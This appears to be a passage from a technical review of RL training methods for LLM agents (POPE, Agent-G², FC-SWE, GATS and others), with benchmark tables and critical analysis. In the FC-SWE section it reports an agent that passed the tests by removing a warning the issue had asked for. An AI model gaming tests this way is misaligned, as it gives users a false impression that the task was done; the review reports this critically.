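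The researchers tested this by telling the model to use the opening silently, without repeating or paraphrasing it. After training this way, the model solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it. This fits their explanation, although the instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways. The result is also a reason to doubt Agent-RLVR's instruction to write as if there had been no hint, because that instruction also discourages a model from openly working through its guidance.

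### How much POPE's guidance added

All scores below are for a single attempt without an opening. The hard problems are the ones used in training, while AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) are separate competitions.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with POPE | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
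| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

The paper's headline result is a score of up to 58% on AIME 2025, against 48% for the untrained model. Most of that gain comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on the same mixture of problems without guidance reached 57.2%, so POPE added about 1.6 points, or half a problem on a 30-problem competition. With 1,000 easy problems, POPE added almost nothing on AIME.

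The evidence for POPE is stronger on harder problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the training mixture, guidance raised the score on the hard training problems from 2.2% to 14.0%. On HMMT, which is generally harder than AIME, it raised the single-attempt score by 3.4 points and pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%. We would expect this pattern if guidance mainly makes new problems solvable, though HMMT is also a small test.

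Training the model to imitate the same human solutions worked much worse. After fine-tuning on complete solutions, the model scored 2.0% on the hard problems, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. When it was instead fine-tuned on only the opening of each solution, followed by a correct continuation it had written itself, it scored 5.1% on the hard problems and 38.1% on AIME. Reinforcement learning afterwards hardly helped, because fine-tuning had left too little variety in the model's attempts.

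POPE still depends on whether the model can understand and build on the opening of the solution. Qu and colleagues expect some problems to require knowledge the model lacks, in which case it may have to learn from the solution directly.

### Agent-G²: an expert's first actions

An agent's head start has to change its environment as well as its prompt. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-G2*, give each training task one expert trajectory, carry out its first actions, and let the agent continue from there. For a trajectory of $L$ actions and a guidance ratio $r$ between 0 and 1, the number of expert actions is

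$$n = \min(\lceil rL\rceil,\; L-1)$$

so the agent always has at least one action left to take. With a 20-step solution and a ratio of 0.6, the expert's first 12 actions are carried out and the agent has to complete the other eight steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of success rises from 12% to 43%. It makes eight attempts from the same point, and GRPO compares them as usual.

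The method aims for a success rate of 50% because, as with tasks of medium difficulty, that gives the most signal. With a success rate of $p$, the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.01 at 1%. The variance is low both when too little help makes nearly every attempt fail and when too much makes nearly every attempt succeed.

The right length of head start differs from task to task. Partway through training, Wang and colleagues tested a range of starting points on each of a few dozen tasks, with 32 attempts from each point. They counted a starting point as useful if the agent succeeded between 40% and 60% of the time. Three schedules that shortened the head start at a fixed pace for all tasks gave a useful starting point only 15% to 23% of the time. A schedule that adjusted the head start to the agent's recent success did so 62% of the time.

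Less training is lost than these figures suggest. A success rate of 35% counts as a miss, but its variance is still 91% of the maximum. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes hitting the target exactly even less important. A group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 99% of the time at a success rate of 50%, and 94% of the time at 30%. Florensa and colleagues used a much wider range, 10% to 90%, and it was enough for their robots.

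### Choosing the length of the head start

Testing several starting points for every task would find a good one, but it requires many extra attempts. Agent-G² instead draws each task's ratio from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and updates the curve using the attempts it already makes for training. It sorts tasks into three groups by the length of the expert's solution. For a task in group $k$, the centre and spread of the curve are

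$$\mu = \mu_{\text{global}} + (0.5 - A_k), \qquad \sigma = \max(V_k,\; 0.1)$$

Here $A_k$ is a running average of the group's success rate, and $V_k$ is a running average of how much that rate varies between tasks. The baseline $\mu_{\text{global}}$ rises by 0.1 after a batch in which fewer than half of attempts succeed, and falls by 0.1 after one in which more than half do. The method keeps both the centre and the drawn ratio between 0 and 1.

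Suppose the baseline is 0.4 and the agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts at long tasks. The centre for those tasks is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. If the spread is 0.2, about two-thirds of the draws fall between 0.4 and 0.8, or 8 to 16 expert actions on a 20-step solution. If 40% of attempts at long tasks succeed in the next batch, the running average moves a fifth of the way from 30% to 40%, to 32%, and the agent gets slightly less help.

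In the main experiment, at training step 5, the agent had only about the last action left to complete. By step 30, the typical head start was 19% of the solution on short tasks and 68% on long ones, and by step 200 the centre was zero for every group. The head start shrinks as the agent improves, whereas GATS, another method, withdraws a teacher on a schedule. Some help remains even at the end, because half the draws around a centre of zero are positive, and any positive ratio gives the agent at least one expert action.

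The agent also learns the expert's part. Alongside GRPO, Agent-G² trains it to reproduce the expert actions in each head start, with half the weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - 0.5\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(a_t^\star \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t^\star$ is the expert's action in situation $s_t$. POPE avoids this kind of imitation, but in Agent-G² it clearly helps. Without it, the agent's success rate on household tasks fell from 95.3% to 86.7%. Imitating only these openings, without reinforcement learning, gave 26.6%, and imitating complete expert trajectories gave 56.3%.

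Two differences probably explain the contrast with POPE. First, the expert's actions are short commands, so copying them is less likely to disrupt the way a model reasons than copying a long mathematical proof. Second, a model solving a maths problem can rework the opening of the solution in its own text, while an agent that takes over at step 13 doesn't practise the first 12 actions in that attempt.

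### Household tasks and online shopping

The household tasks come from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text simulation built alongside a visual one. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agent reads descriptions of a room and issues commands to move around, open drawers and handle objects. It usually has to find the object first, so starting partway along an expert's solution may spare it most of the search. In the original experiments, an agent that learned by acting in the text simulation succeeded at 10% of tasks in unfamiliar visual rooms, compared with 5% for an identical agent trained on recorded demonstrations.

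The second benchmark, *WebShop* (2022), is a simulated shop with over 1.1 million products from Amazon. The agent must search, click through pages and buy a product that fits a written request. According to *Model What Matters* (2026), a purchase succeeds if the product, its options and its price all meet the request. The agent has up to 15 steps in that paper.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the table, BEACON is the strongest method they tested that uses no expert opening. The target-accuracy schedule gives every task the same ratio and adjusts it to keep the batch's success rate near 80%. Enumeration tries every candidate starting point for each task.

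| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of complete trajectories | 56.3% | 64.9% | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| Target-accuracy schedule | 93.8% | 92.9% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Enumeration | 86.0% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 89.8% |
| Agent-G² | 95.3% | 98.4% | 78.9% | 84.4% |

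Agent-G² beats plain GRPO by 18 to 23 points in every column, far more than chance would explain. Its advantage over a simple schedule is much less certain. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, it leads the target-accuracy schedule by 1.5 points, but the standard deviation across five Agent-G² training runs is 2.3 points. If the schedule's results varied as much, the lead would be about one standard error.

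Most of the benefit may therefore come from giving the agent a head start and roughly adjusting how long that head start is. When Wang and colleagues treated all tasks as one group, Agent-G² scored 89.1%, below the simple schedule that aimed for 80% success. The difference could be due to chance, or a 50% success rate may not be the best target on ALFWorld.

The role of the bell curve is also unclear. Always starting from its centre gave 89.8%, and drawing evenly from the range $\mu \pm \sigma$ gave 88.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that covering a range of starting points matters more than the exact shape of the curve, but the even draws did slightly worse than always starting from the centre. The even draws also had a standard deviation only 58% as large as the bell curve's, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of shape.

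On WebShop with the larger model, enumeration beat Agent-G² by more than five points, so finding a better starting point for each task can be worthwhile. But enumeration is much slower. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, a training step took 425 seconds, compared with 88 for Agent-G² and 80 for the target-accuracy schedule.

### Expert trajectories and replay

Agent-G² needs an expert trajectory for every training task, but people have recorded few such trajectories, even for popular benchmarks. WebShop has 12,087 shopping requests, but *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) reports only 1,010 human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues used a pool of expert trajectories that two earlier methods had also used.

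The environment must also respond to the expert's actions in the same way each time, which a live website can't guarantee. On a shopping site, a product might sell out or move to another page, and the expert's twelfth click would then lead somewhere else. POPE doesn't have this problem because its starting point is just text.

Software repair tasks usually come with the final patch, but not the searches, edits and test runs that led to it. To use Agent-G² on them, a trainer would first need a record of a person or a stronger agent solving each task, and the hardest tasks are the least likely to have one. Agent-RLVR's teacher, by contrast, could write its hints from the patch and the record of the failed attempt.

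## FC-SWE: retrying with the record of the failed attempt

A failed attempt at a software task leaves a patch that doesn't work and test output that often shows why. GRPO reduces both to a reward of zero. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), from NVIDIA and Tsinghua University, shows the agent its failed patch and the test output, then lets it try again. The method uses no teacher model or reference solution.

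### A second attempt after every failure

The agent makes eight independent attempts at each task. Whenever a patch fails the tests, the system resets the repository and starts another attempt. On the new attempt, the agent sees the bug report, its failed patch and an excerpt from the test output, and the prompt lets it keep, revise or discard the old patch. In the dask case, it would see the patch that changed the block size to one and the failure of the remaining test. During training, a chain ends after a success or after two attempts.

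The record stays in the prompt when the trainer updates the model, whereas Agent-RLVR removes its hints. The update therefore trains the agent to act on information it had during the attempt. The copied patch and test output don't count towards the loss.

### Rewards and comparisons within a chain

Each attempt keeps its own reward, so a chain whose first attempt fails and second succeeds has rewards of 0 and 1. Giving both attempts the final reward would reward a patch that the tests had rejected.

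LaMer, an earlier method for agents that play games and shop online, does the opposite. It gives a failed attempt a discounted share of the reward from later ones, to encourage the agent to explore first and use what it learned afterwards (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*). *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes PivoARL, in which the agent identifies the turn where it went wrong and retries from there. Earlier turns share the credit for a later success, but the mistaken turn and those after it do not. Without this separation of credit, the success rate within three attempts fell from 78.1% to 54.6% in Minesweeper, but only from 94.5% to 91.8% on ALFWorld's household tasks.

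FC-SWE then compares all the attempts that the agent actually made at a task, both initial attempts and retries, as one group. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - b_i}{s_i}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and sample standard deviation of the *other* attempts' rewards. If the others all have the same reward, $s_i$ is zero and the advantage is simply $r_i - b_i$.

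Suppose one chain succeeds on its first attempt, and another fails and then succeeds on the retry. The three attempts then have rewards {1, 0, 1}. For the failure, the other two rewards are both 1, so its advantage is $0 - 1 = -1$. For each success, the other two rewards are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so its advantage is $0.5/0.71 \approx +0.71$.

Retries can also provide a signal when every first attempt fails. If one of the eight retries succeeds after all eight first attempts fail, that retry gets +1 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. But the successful retry had a failure record in its prompt. As with HiLL's hints, any gain on first attempts depends on the model carrying over what it learned to prompts without that record. If all 16 attempts fail, the task still provides no signal.

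Pooling the attempts can bias the average update. A baseline normally avoids this because it doesn't depend on the attempt under evaluation, but in FC-SWE, an attempt that fails adds a retry to its own comparison group. If the retry in the example had failed too, the rewards would have been {1, 0, 0}, and the same initial failure would have received −0.71 instead of −1. Liufu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, but they don't measure how much this matters.

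The pooled group also compares attempts that started with different information. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a method for agents that work in a command-line terminal, avoids this. It keeps the environment as the failed attempt left it, makes 16 new attempts from that state and compares them only with each other. A nine-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 34.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 28.0% with ordinary GRPO, a difference of about six of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The result supports training on recovery, but it doesn't show that separate groups work better than a pooled one, since nobody has compared the two directly.

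### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Liufu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on 4,518 tasks from R2E-Gym, the collection that DeepSWE's developers used. They trained a second copy with GRPO and tested both on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with different agent software than in training. For the results in the table, every model received its failed patch and the test output before each retry.

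| Training | Solved on first attempt | Within two | Within eleven | Initial failures fixed by second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% | 61.1% | 11.6% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 67.3% | 15.7% |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 70.7% | 19.0% |

The first-attempt score measures how well the agent does without a record of a failed attempt. FC-SWE's lead of 2.9 points on this score is modest. It equals about 14 tasks, while the GRPO model's score varied by 27 tasks across three evaluation runs (206, 179 and 198 solved). On the training tasks, FC-SWE's first attempts did no better than GRPO's over the first 70 updates. Each method had only one training run.

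FC-SWE had most of its 3.4-point lead within eleven attempts after the first attempt alone. Of the tasks that each model failed at first, FC-SWE eventually solved 50%, GRPO 47% and the untrained model 46%. These figures may understate the benefit of training, because the tasks a stronger model fails tend to be harder. But they are only weak evidence that training with one retry taught the agent to keep improving over ten.

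### Feedback against a fresh attempt

A second attempt can succeed by chance, so Liufu and colleagues compared retries that included the failure record with fresh attempts at the same tasks. Including the record lowered the share of failures fixed from 13.7% to 11.6% for the untrained model and from 18.6% to 15.7% for the GRPO model. Only the FC-SWE model did better with the record, which raised its share from 17.0% to 19.0%.

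In one published example, a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the GRPO model was given the record of its failed patch and submitted the same patch again, while the FC-SWE model revised its own failed patch and passed. Overall, though, feedback gave FC-SWE only about 17 extra successes in 874 retries, so the evidence for the reversal is only suggestive.

The finding also makes the main comparison less favourable to FC-SWE, because the GRPO model did worse when it was shown its failures. If it made a fresh second attempt instead, it would solve about 50.2% of tasks within two attempts, and FC-SWE's lead would shrink from 4.3 points to 2.6.

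The test output seems to be the useful part of the record. The FC-SWE model fixed 20.4% of its failures when its prompt included only the test output, 1.4 points more than when it also included the failed patch. With only the patch, it fixed 15.7%, fewer than with no record at all. The patch may tie the agent to an approach that doesn't work, but the 1.4-point difference is too small to settle this.

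Another version of the training kept the retries but left out the failure record. With the record restored at test time, the resulting model solved 40.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 47.9% within two, fixing only 12.6% of its initial failures. Extra practice may therefore account for about half of FC-SWE's first-attempt gain over GRPO, but the better second attempts depended on training with the record.

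Giving each attempt its own reward also appears to help. When both attempts in a chain received the final result, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 54.8% to 51.8%. This comparison used a single evaluation run per model, and more than half of the difference came from first attempts. When the researchers also removed a penalty for invalid tool calls and malformed reasoning, success during training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three updates. They didn't test removing the penalty while each attempt kept its own reward.

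### Extra training attempts and visible tests

FC-SWE had more training data than GRPO. Both methods made 128 initial attempts per update, but FC-SWE also retried every failure, adding up to 128 more. Liufu and colleagues leave a comparison with equal computation to future work. The closest available control is their version without the failure record, since it also makes extra attempts. Jiang and colleagues made a more even comparison when they tested LaMer. Their agent made up to three attempts in each of eight chains, so they gave the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline 24 attempts per task.

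The scores for two or more attempts depend on information that an agent on SWE-bench Verified doesn't normally have. After each failure, the agent sees output from the benchmark's own tests, and it stops as soon as a patch passes. The 70.7% figure is therefore not comparable with DeepSWE's 71.0% for at least one correct patch in 16 attempts without such feedback. A developer who asks an agent to fix a new bug may not have a test for it yet.

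The agent can also use this output to satisfy the tests instead of the request. The Astropy issue proposed warning users before changing how tables handle a certain kind of array. FC-SWE's initial patch changed the behavior and added a warning, and it failed the tests. The agent then removed the warning, and the patch passed. Liufu and colleagues note that passing the tests doesn't show that the patch followed the proposal.

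First-attempt scores avoid this problem, but FC-SWE's may be a little high because the researchers chose its checkpoint partly by its performance on 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

### Feedback only when every attempt fails

FC-SWE retries after every failure, even when other attempts at the task succeed. MulFeRL and ContextRL use feedback only when every attempt in a group fails, and in their main experiments a stronger model writes that feedback.

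Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, train models on maths problems. When all eight answers fail, GPT-4o summarises the main mistake and suggests how to fix it. The trainer places this advice inside the model's reasoning, and the model writes eight new answers. It can go through up to two such rounds. If a round produces both successes and failures, GRPO compares them. If all eight new answers succeed, GRPO has no contrast, so MulFeRL pairs each success $y^+$ with a failure $y^-$ from the previous round:

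$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[s(y^+\mid c^+) - s(y^-\mid c^-) - \gamma\right]\right), \qquad s(y\mid c) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid c)}$$

Here $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the contexts in which the model wrote the two answers, $|y|$ is an answer's length, $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin. The loss resembles DPO's, but DPO's derivation doesn't apply because it requires both answers to have the same prompt, and only $c^+$ is certain to include the latest advice.

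The loss still helped in practice. Removing it lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 24.0% to 19.7%, and removing the feedback rounds altogether lowered the score to 16.0%. Like FC-SWE, MulFeRL keeps feedback in the context during the update, yet the gains carried over to tests without feedback. Across eight benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 68.4% with MulFeRL and 61.2% with GRPO. When an untrained copy of the same model wrote the feedback, the average was 65.6%, so more than half of the gain didn't require a stronger model. MulFeRL used more computation than GRPO because each feedback round adds new answers.

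*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter model on questions about images. When all eight of the model's attempts at a question fail, a larger model compares each wrong answer with a reference solution and writes a report on its mistakes. The smaller model then tries again with its wrong answer and the report in its context. The trainer keeps correct answers that mention neither, deletes the wrong answer and report from the context before training, and adds the corrected answers to the original eight failures. GRPO can then compare successes with failures as though the model had written them all from the question alone.

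This recovered at least one correct answer for 8.56% of the training questions. Across the eight benchmarks used to test the parts of the method, removing the second round of answers lowered the average score from 66.7% to 65.1%. When the model tried again without a mistake report, the average was 66.4%, so most of the benefit came from asking for a correction rather than from the report. FC-SWE's agent, by contrast, needed the test output to do better than a fresh attempt.

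*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also removes feedback before training, but for coding agents. The system saves the files and the transcript after every turn. If both initial attempts at a task fail, the agent reads the test output, chooses earlier turns to return to and writes a new next step for each. The trainer then deletes the agent's analysis of the failure and reinforces the continuations that succeed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4% to 64.0% with SPROUT but fell to 39.3% with GRPO. GRPO also lowered the model's score on another of the three benchmarks, so part of SPROUT's lead comes from a poor baseline run.

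Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the deleted analysis still influenced what the agent wrote. The model may therefore learn to act on information it won't have, as with Agent-RLVR's deleted hints.

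## GATS: a teacher that scores every token and then withdraws

FC-SWE gets no training signal from a task when every retry fails too. A teacher model can still provide one by scoring each token of a failed attempt. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced gap-adaptive teacher scheduling, or GATS, which trains an agent on both these scores and the end-of-task reward. The teacher can be much smaller than the student, because GATS removes it once the student performs as well as the teacher.

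### Scoring the student's own tokens

GATS uses on-policy distillation, in which the student makes the attempt and the teacher only scores it. The advantage of token $y_n$ in context $h_n$ is

$$A_n = \log \pi_T(y_n\mid h_n) - \log \pi_\theta(y_n\mid h_n)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the probability that the teacher gives the token and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the student gives it. Suppose the student is working on the dask bug and writes a 1 as the new block size. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.05, its advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.40) \approx -2.08$, and the update makes it less likely. If the teacher had given it 0.80, the advantage would have been +0.69. The formula does not include the reward, so the token still gets −2.08 when all eight attempts fail.

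The scores also help with credit assignment. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, shows a model treating a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from everything before it.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues developed the approach in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) to compress large models into students up to 38 times smaller. They tested it on summarisation, translation and arithmetic, and also proposed combining it with a reward. Thinking Machines compares it to a chess coach who grades every move, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the player finds out only who won. A teacher's scores provide information at every token, while a pass-or-fail result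 carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average when the success rate is 1%.

On-policy distillation can save a great deal of computation. Thinking Machines cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who used it to raise a model's score on AIME 2024 to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Developers now use it to train larger models too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers.

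### When a teacher starts to do harm

A teacher is less useful once the student has caught up with it. To measure this decline, Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher on ALFWorld's household tasks and took eight checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter student at different skill levels. They trained each checkpoint for another 15 updates, once with GRPO alone and once with GRPO plus the teacher's scores at a fixed weight.

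| Teacher's success rate before the 15 updates | Student's success rate after them, compared with GRPO alone |
|---|---|
| 41.3 points above the student's | 14.1 points higher |
| 31.7 points above | 6.0 points higher |
| 19.0 points above | 5.2 points higher |
| 14.3 points above | 3.4 points higher |
| 9.6 points above | 2.2 points higher |
| 0.8 points below | 3.0 points lower |
| 4.0 points below | 11.7 points lower |
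| 9.9 points below | 20.8 points lower |

The benefit shrank as the gap closed, and became a loss at about the point where the student overtook the teacher. The token advantage explains why. Suppose the student opens the right drawer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are 60% and 40%. The right drawer then has an advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.9) \approx -0.41$ and the wrong one has $\ln(0.4/0.1) \approx +1.39$, so the update makes the student more likely to open the wrong drawer. Averaged over the student's own choices, the advantage is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the two models' probabilities match. Distillation therefore pulls the student towards the teacher even when the student is better.

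*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem as unlearning behaviour that the reward has shown to be good. To avoid this, it leaves an attempt out of the distillation loss when the teacher's scores conflict with the reward.

The idea of a temporary, weaker teacher is older than language-model agents. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) used a small network to teach a larger one to play 30 three-dimensional games. The teacher scored 39.7 on a scale where 100 is human performance, and a large network trained without a teacher scored 51.9. With a constant teacher weight of 1, the student reached only 41.2. Reducing the weight during training helped, but the best schedule was hard to know in advance. The student reached 60.8 when the weight fell steadily to zero over the first fifth of training, but only 53.1 when it fell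 over the first two-fifths.

### Tying the teacher's weight to the gap

GATS sets the weight from the two models' success rates instead. At update $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \max\!\left(1-\frac{M_{S,t}}{M_T},\;0\right)$$

Here $M_{S,t}$ is the student's average success rate over the previous five updates, and $M_T$ is the teacher's average over the last five updates of its own training. If the teacher's average is 0.60, the weight is $1 - 0.15/0.60 = 0.75$ when the student's average is 0.15, and 0.25 when it is 0.45. When the student reaches 0.60, the weight becomes zero and stays there, even if the student later gets worse. Training then continues with GRPO alone and needs no computation from the teacher.

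The rule assumes that the gap in success rates measures how much the student can learn from the teacher, which may not always be true. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation from even a higher-scoring teacher works only if the teacher has abilities the student did not encounter in its own training and the two models reason in compatible ways.

### ATOD and SOD

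Huang and colleagues compared GATS with two other methods that adjust a teacher's influence. ATOD, from Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, reduces the teacher's weight in a straight line over a set number of updates while increasing the weight of the reward. It also gives each turn its own weight in the distillation part of the update:

$$w_k = 1-(1-\tilde d_k)(1-\tilde h_k)$$

where $\tilde d_k$ measures the disagreement between teacher and student on turn $k$, and $\tilde h_k$ measures the student's uncertainty, both scaled from 0 to 1 within the attempt. A turn with a disagreement of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.9. Only a turn that is low on both counts has little influence.

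*SOD* keeps the teacher throughout training and treats disagreement in the opposite way, lowering a turn's weight as disagreement grows. It does so because Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one wrong tool call often leads to others, and that the teacher's scores become unreliable as the transcript moves away from anything the teacher would have produced. The formula multiplies the ratios between successive turns, but most terms cancel, leaving roughly $w_k = d_1/d_k$ up to a cap, where $d_k$ is the disagreement at turn $k$. A turn with four times the disagreement of the first turn gets a quarter of the weight.

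Both methods did well in their original experiments, where the teacher was larger than the student. Tan and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a four-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 68.9% on three agent benchmarks. The student averaged 40.3% with GRPO, 64.9% with distillation alone and 71.6% with ATOD. With a four-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, distillation alone gave 68.1%, no better than GRPO's 68.9%. The larger teacher also scored 68.9%, so it had no lead over a student trained with GRPO, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding. SOD's students, which used tools for maths, science and coding problems, scored below their teacher. The larger student averaged 43.0% with SOD and 36.3% with ordinary distillation, while the teacher scored 61.6%.

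### Results with small teachers

Huang and colleagues used small teachers for larger students, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They trained Qwen2.5 models for 150 updates on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of primary-school science experiments. The averages below cover five tests, one on WebShop and two each on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (familiar and unfamiliar settings). Students had no teacher during testing.

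| Training | 1.5B teacher, 7B student | 1.5B teacher, 14B student | 3B teacher, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | 40.9% | 40.9% | 50.8% |
| Untrained student | 9.2% | 30.3% | 9.2% |
| GRPO | 53.0% | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| GRPO with a permanent teacher | 39.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% |
| SOD | 42.1% | 39.4% | 53.2% |
| ATOD | 49.7% | 47.7% | 61.2% |
| GATS | 64.8% | 66.3% | 64.7% |

With a permanent teacher, every student finished within two points of its teacher's score, even the 14-billion-parameter one, which reached 61.9% without a teacher. GATS beat GRPO by almost 12 points with the smaller student and by 4.4 with the larger one.

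The larger student's gain came entirely from ALFWorld and WebShop. On ScienceWorld, GATS scored 52.1% on familiar tasks and GRPO 51.6%, while on unfamiliar tasks GATS scored 42.2% and GRPO 42.7%. Each difference is two episodes out of 384. The teacher solved only about 13% of the ScienceWorld tasks, while the student solved more than 25% before any training, so GATS probably dropped the teacher almost immediately. Keeping the teacher throughout training left the student at 17.5% on familiar tasks, lower than before training.

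The permanent teacher in this comparison had a weight of 1, the highest that GATS uses. A permanent teacher with a lower weight can do much better. In *RetireOPD*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher's scores a weight of 0.01. Their teacher was the same size as the student but could also read written advice on the task. On ALFWorld, a three-billion-parameter student reached 75.0% with GRPO, 82.8% with a permanent teacher and 93.8% with a teacher that was withdrawn partway through training. The low scores for permanent teachers in GATS's experiments therefore depend partly on how weak those teachers were and how heavily their scores were weighted.

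### Whether the timing matters

It is less clear that a weight based on performance works better than a simple timetable. Huang and colleagues tested timetables that reduced the teacher's weight linearly, using the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and the smaller student. GATS averaged 69.7% over three tests. The timetables averaged 68.3% when they faded the teacher out over 20 updates, 59.6% over 40, 63.3% over 60 and 63.5% over 80.

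These results look very noisy. On ScienceWorld, the student scored 47.1% when the teacher faded over 20 updates, 29.7% over 40 and 45.1% over 60. There is no obvious reason for the middle timetable to be so much worse, so luck in a single training run can probably shift a score by 15 points or so. Huang and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, but always using the same final checkpoint, so their averages reduce the noise from testing but not from training. GATS's lead of 1.4 points over the best timetable is therefore weak evidence. Its lead over permanent teachers is more convincing, because it is at least 13 points in all three combinations of teacher and student.

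Other experiments support removing the teacher, regardless of how the moment is chosen. In the cleanest comparison, *RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, then continued training from a single checkpoint at step 200 in four ways: removing the teacher, keeping it, reducing its weight or updating it. Removing the teacher led to the highest scores. Because all four runs started from the same checkpoint, luck earlier in training cannot explain the difference. However, the model wrote single answers that were graded against a list of criteria, and the teacher was a copy of the starting model that could see those criteria.

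*Residual Advantage* (2026) compared distillation followed by reinforcement learning with doing both at once. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.4% on benchmarks including AIME 2025 when distillation came first, and 26.1% with a constant mixture of the two.

Tan and colleagues also found that fixed weights did worse than weights that changed gradually, by an average of almost ten points across six combinations of student and benchmark. Nearly two-thirds of the total gap came from one combination, their smallest student on WebShop.

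RetireOPD uses a stricter rule than GATS. It removes the teacher only when the student has reached 90% of the teacher's success rate and the difference between their token probabilities has stopped shrinking. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, that difference stopped shrinking between steps 50 and 90, depending on the model and task, which is a reason to doubt that one timetable would suit them all. Nobody has compared this rule directly with GATS's.

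### Someone has to train the teacher

Every GATS teacher had learned the task through GRPO, so a small model had to find its first successes without help before it could guide a larger one. A bigger model that has never practised the task is a poor substitute. Yu and colleagues gave an untrained seven-billion-parameter model written advice on ALFWorld, and it solved only 23.4% of the tasks. Their three-billion-parameter student, trained by distillation alone, reached 38.3% with an untrained seven-billion-parameter teacher and 74.2% with a teacher of its own size that had practised.

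Researchers at Thinking Machines trained a model on maths with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that distillation is a shortcut once that strategy is known.

Searching with a small model can still save computation. Huang and colleagues compared GATS with GRPO using equal amounts of computation, including what it took to train the three-billion-parameter teacher. With the computation needed for 150 GRPO updates, the seven-billion-parameter student's success rate on ALFWorld during training was 84.9% with GATS and 71.9% with GRPO. On WebShop the rates were 77.1% and 64.0%, and on ScienceWorld 46.0% and 27.8%.

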